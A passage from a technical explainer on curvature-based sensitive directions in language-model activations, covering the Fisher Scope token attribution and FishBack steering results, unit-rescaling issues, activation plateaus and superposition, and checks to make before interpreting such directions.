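In a language model, a sensitive direction can help identify which words in a prompt a prediction depends on. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) take u at the final hidden state y, where the last layer's weights and the output probabilities give the curvature matrix directly. They then measure how strongly each input token can push y along u. A token's score, which they call Fisher Scope, is the length of uᵀJ_t, where J_t holds the derivatives of y with respect to the vector for token t. A single backward pass from the scalar uᵀy, with u held constant, gives the scores of all the tokens.

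This score can understate how much a token matters. The largest curvature at the token itself is at least λ₁‖uᵀJ_t‖², but it can be larger because the token may also move the output through directions of the final state other than u.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. A larger drop means the method found more important tokens. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where each passage ends in a word that depends on distant context, and 1,000 from a set of German–English translations. The main baseline, input-times-gradient, multiplies each entry of a token's vector by the gradient of the correct token's logit and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average drops on LAMBADA.

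| Model | Random tokens | Input-times-gradient | Fisher Scope | Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Fisher Scope had a larger average drop than input-times-gradient in all 12 combinations of model and data set, by 0.02 to 0.11. The gains are small, but Fisher Scope achieves them without the correct token, which input-times-gradient uses. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, the advantage disappeared on Gemma-3 1B.

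They also report that their methods significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations. That count uses the best of their methods in each combination, so it isn't a result for Fisher Scope alone. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a zero input to the real one, beat all of their methods.

Temperature Scope replaces u with the direction of the final state, which controls how sharply the output distribution peaks. It matched or beat Fisher Scope on four of the six models in the table, although its direction is not guaranteed to be the most sensitive one.

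On LLaMA-3.2 1B with LAMBADA, u accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the top ten eigenvectors for about 65%. Scores that combined up to 256 eigenvectors were only marginally better than those from u alone, and each eigenvector needs its own backward pass. A likely explanation is that the important tokens move the final state along many directions at once, so the choice of direction hardly affects their ranking. The benchmark supports using u to rank tokens, but it is weak evidence that u is better for this than other directions.

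### Steering around the sensitive directions

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to a middle layer's activation while the model runs. In *FishBack*, Wang and Zhao (2026) use the curvature matrix at that layer to choose a vector that changes one property of the output and disturbs the rest as little as possible, so their method tends to avoid u.

Let q be the gradient, with respect to the activation, of a score for the desired property. Among all steps r that raise the score by a fixed amount, qᵀr = ρ, the one with the smallest quadratic divergence is

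r = ρH⁻¹q / (qᵀH⁻¹q).

Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each component of q by its eigenvalue, which shrinks the sensitive components most. In the small model, with H = diag(2.25, 0.5) and q = (1, 1), the best step is ρ(0.18, 0.82). A step along q itself, ρ(0.5, 0.5), raises the score by the same amount but causes 68% more divergence. Since H is nearly singular in practice, Wang and Zhao add a small constant to its diagonal before inverting it.

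They steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B towards different verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", and compared methods at equal probability of the target form. In the median case on GPT-2 Small, steering along q alone changed the distribution over the other tokens 1.30 times as much as their method did. At the early and middle layers of the larger models, the ratio was 1.79 for Llama-3-8B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B ratio covers a minority of cases, because steering along q reached the target in fewer than 40% of attempts on that model. At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, the difference was not significant.

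These comparisons are indirect evidence that the quadratic approximation remains useful on real models at practical step sizes. Wang and Zhao tested it directly on synthetic softmax models, where they could compute the best direction exactly. The direction computed from H, H⁻¹q, had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best direction, even though the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which their theory guarantees accuracy. That radius comes from a worst-case bound, so the approximation can still be accurate beyond it. The test does not establish that u remains the most sensitive direction over such distances, because H⁻¹q is mostly made of insensitive directions.

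Their measurements also indicate how many directions matter in a middle layer. The measure is an effective rank, which equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues when those are all equal and is smaller when a few dominate. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. For the larger models, with 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6, but this was calculated from only the top 50 eigenvalues.

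Computing those 50 eigenvalues took 140 curvature–vector products per case. Fast attention routines interfered with forward-mode differentiation, so Wang and Zhao approximated Jd with central differences, using two forward passes, then applied Jᵀ with an exact backward pass. They kept only the 1,000 most probable tokens in the output curvature. This is a lot of computation for a training step but feasible for studying individual prompts.

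### What the direction depends on

Each input has its own dominant direction. To find a direction that matters across many prompts, a researcher can average the matrices H and run power iteration on the average, which only requires averaging the products Hd. Averaging the vectors u doesn't work, because their signs are arbitrary, so they can cancel.

The direction is also specific to one layer. Wang and Zhao tried using the curvature matrix for the final hidden state at earlier layers, without accounting for the layers in between. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, this disturbed the other tokens 1.35 to 3.56 times as much as using the correct matrix.

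Rescaling a model's activations can change u without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the two inputs of the small model are activations of ReLU units. Dividing the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 3, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3, leaves every output unchanged. But H changes from diag(2.25, 0.5) to diag(2.25, 4.5), so u now points along the second activation instead of the first. This happens because the Euclidean norm treats equal numerical changes in any activation as equally large, which nothing in the network justifies.

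One remedy is to measure each perturbation r against the natural variation of the activations. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over many prompts, this means limiting rᵀΣ⁻¹r instead of the Euclidean length of r. The best perturbation is then Σ^½v, where v is the top eigenvector of Σ^½HΣ^½, and it describes the same change to the model whatever the units. But it now depends on which prompts the researcher used to estimate Σ.

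Multiplying all the activations by the same number t does not change u but divides every eigenvalue by t². A layer with activations ten times as long can therefore have a hundredth of the curvature just because of this difference in scale. To compare layers, it is better to set the radius as a fraction of the activation's length.

When the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the result to report is the plane of their eigenvectors, not a single vector in it.

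### Activation plateaus and larger changes

The curvature at an activation describes only infinitesimal changes, and language models can respond very differently to larger ones. Researchers have found that small perturbations of an activation often have little effect on later layers, while larger ones have a strong effect. They call the region of little effect an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim study which directions leave the plateau with the smallest perturbation in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026).

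They start from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features, such as the language or sentiment of a text, than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each feature interferes slightly with others. According to theory, a model computing with such features must suppress this interference while preserving real signals, so it should be more sensitive along one feature's direction than along a mixture of two.

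They compared six kinds of direction. Three are candidate features:

- contrastive directions, which are average differences between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home";
- directions from MELBO, a search method that maximises the change in a later layer;
- directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into a few active components.

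The controls were directions of greatest variance in the activations (PCA directions), random directions, and average differences between activations for unrelated prompts.

For each direction, they rotated an early-layer activation towards it by a growing angle, keeping the activation's length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. They recorded the angle at which the median movement over 30 short prompts crossed a threshold. Then they repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p, assuming the response depends on the sum of the pth powers of the perturbation's components along the two directions.

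With p = 2, the response is a quadratic form, like rᵀHr, and a mixture of two directions has no disadvantage beyond what their sensitivities imply. With p above 2, the pure directions are more effective than their mixtures. The fitted exponent was about 2.3 for contrastive directions across six models, smaller but still above 2 for MELBO and autoencoder directions, and about 2 for random and PCA directions. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs an angle whose sine is only about 5% larger to produce the same response as either direction alone.

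No analysis of H could find this effect, because the response to sufficiently small steps is always quadratic and an exponent above 2 can appear only at finite step sizes. The eigenvectors of H must also be perpendicular, and there are no more of them than the activation has dimensions, while superposition requires more features than dimensions.

The most sensitive direction inside a plateau, u, can be a blend of features even if steps along the individual features leave the plateau first. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.1, and the response is the sum of the squared components along them. The curvature is 1.01 along each feature but 1.10 along the line halfway between them, so u is an even mixture of the two. If the response used fourth powers instead, a unit step would produce a response of 1.0001 along either feature and 0.605 along the mixture.

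### Does a sensitive direction mean something?

The best evidence that a sensitive direction can be informative about a model comes from MELBO, which searches for such directions using perturbations of finite size, without labels or concepts. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, adding these directions to an activation at sufficient strength produces interpretable changes in the text. They also found that MELBO directions, like those built from known concepts, had an exponent above 2, which supports the same conclusion. Berardino and colleagues' early-layer results provide some support from vision, where a network's sensitivities partly matched what people notice.

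Some evidence also counts against reading the direction as information about a model. Berardino and colleagues cite earlier work that found image distortions that people can't see but that make networks misclassify objects. A model can also be sensitive to a direction because moving along it disrupts the whole computation, even if the direction represents nothing in particular. In the token-ranking test, the direction that sets the model's overall confidence did about as well as u, although it represents no specific content.

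A meaningful direction doesn't have to be sensitive, either. Wang and Zhao changed verb forms with less disturbance by moving away from the sensitive directions. A property of a text may also have little influence on the next token but matter several sentences later, and the curvature of the next-token distribution doesn't measure this later effect.

Steering tests don't establish that a direction is one of the model's features either. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a contrastive direction for low wealth produced completions about poverty, adding one for gender produced feminine-coded completions, and combining the two produced both effects. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that even interpretable effects like these are not sufficient evidence, because an added vector may have its effect through only one of its components.

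On this evidence, high curvature justifies investigating a direction but not naming it. The argument from units is the strongest reason for caution.

### Checks before interpreting a direction

Three checks separate a stable property of the model from an artefact of the method.

1. Run power iteration from at least five random starts, and compare both the Rayleigh quotients and the directions. If the quotients agree but the directions don't, use Lanczos iteration to find the top few eigenvectors and study the space they span.
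2. Compare the direction with random directions of equal length. This is an easy test to pass: if 18 of 768 directions shared all the curvature equally, u would have about 43 times the curvature of an average random direction whether or not it meant anything. Differences between activations from unrelated prompts are a harder control, because they resemble the changes that occur naturally in the model.
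3. Measure the true divergence D at several radii, along both u and −u, and compare it with ½ε²λ₁. Growth much faster than the formula predicts suggests that the perturbation is leaving a plateau, and the ranking of directions may change there. At each radius, also list the tokens whose probabilities changed most: a direction that raises related words on many prompts is a better candidate for a feature than one that only flattens the distribution.
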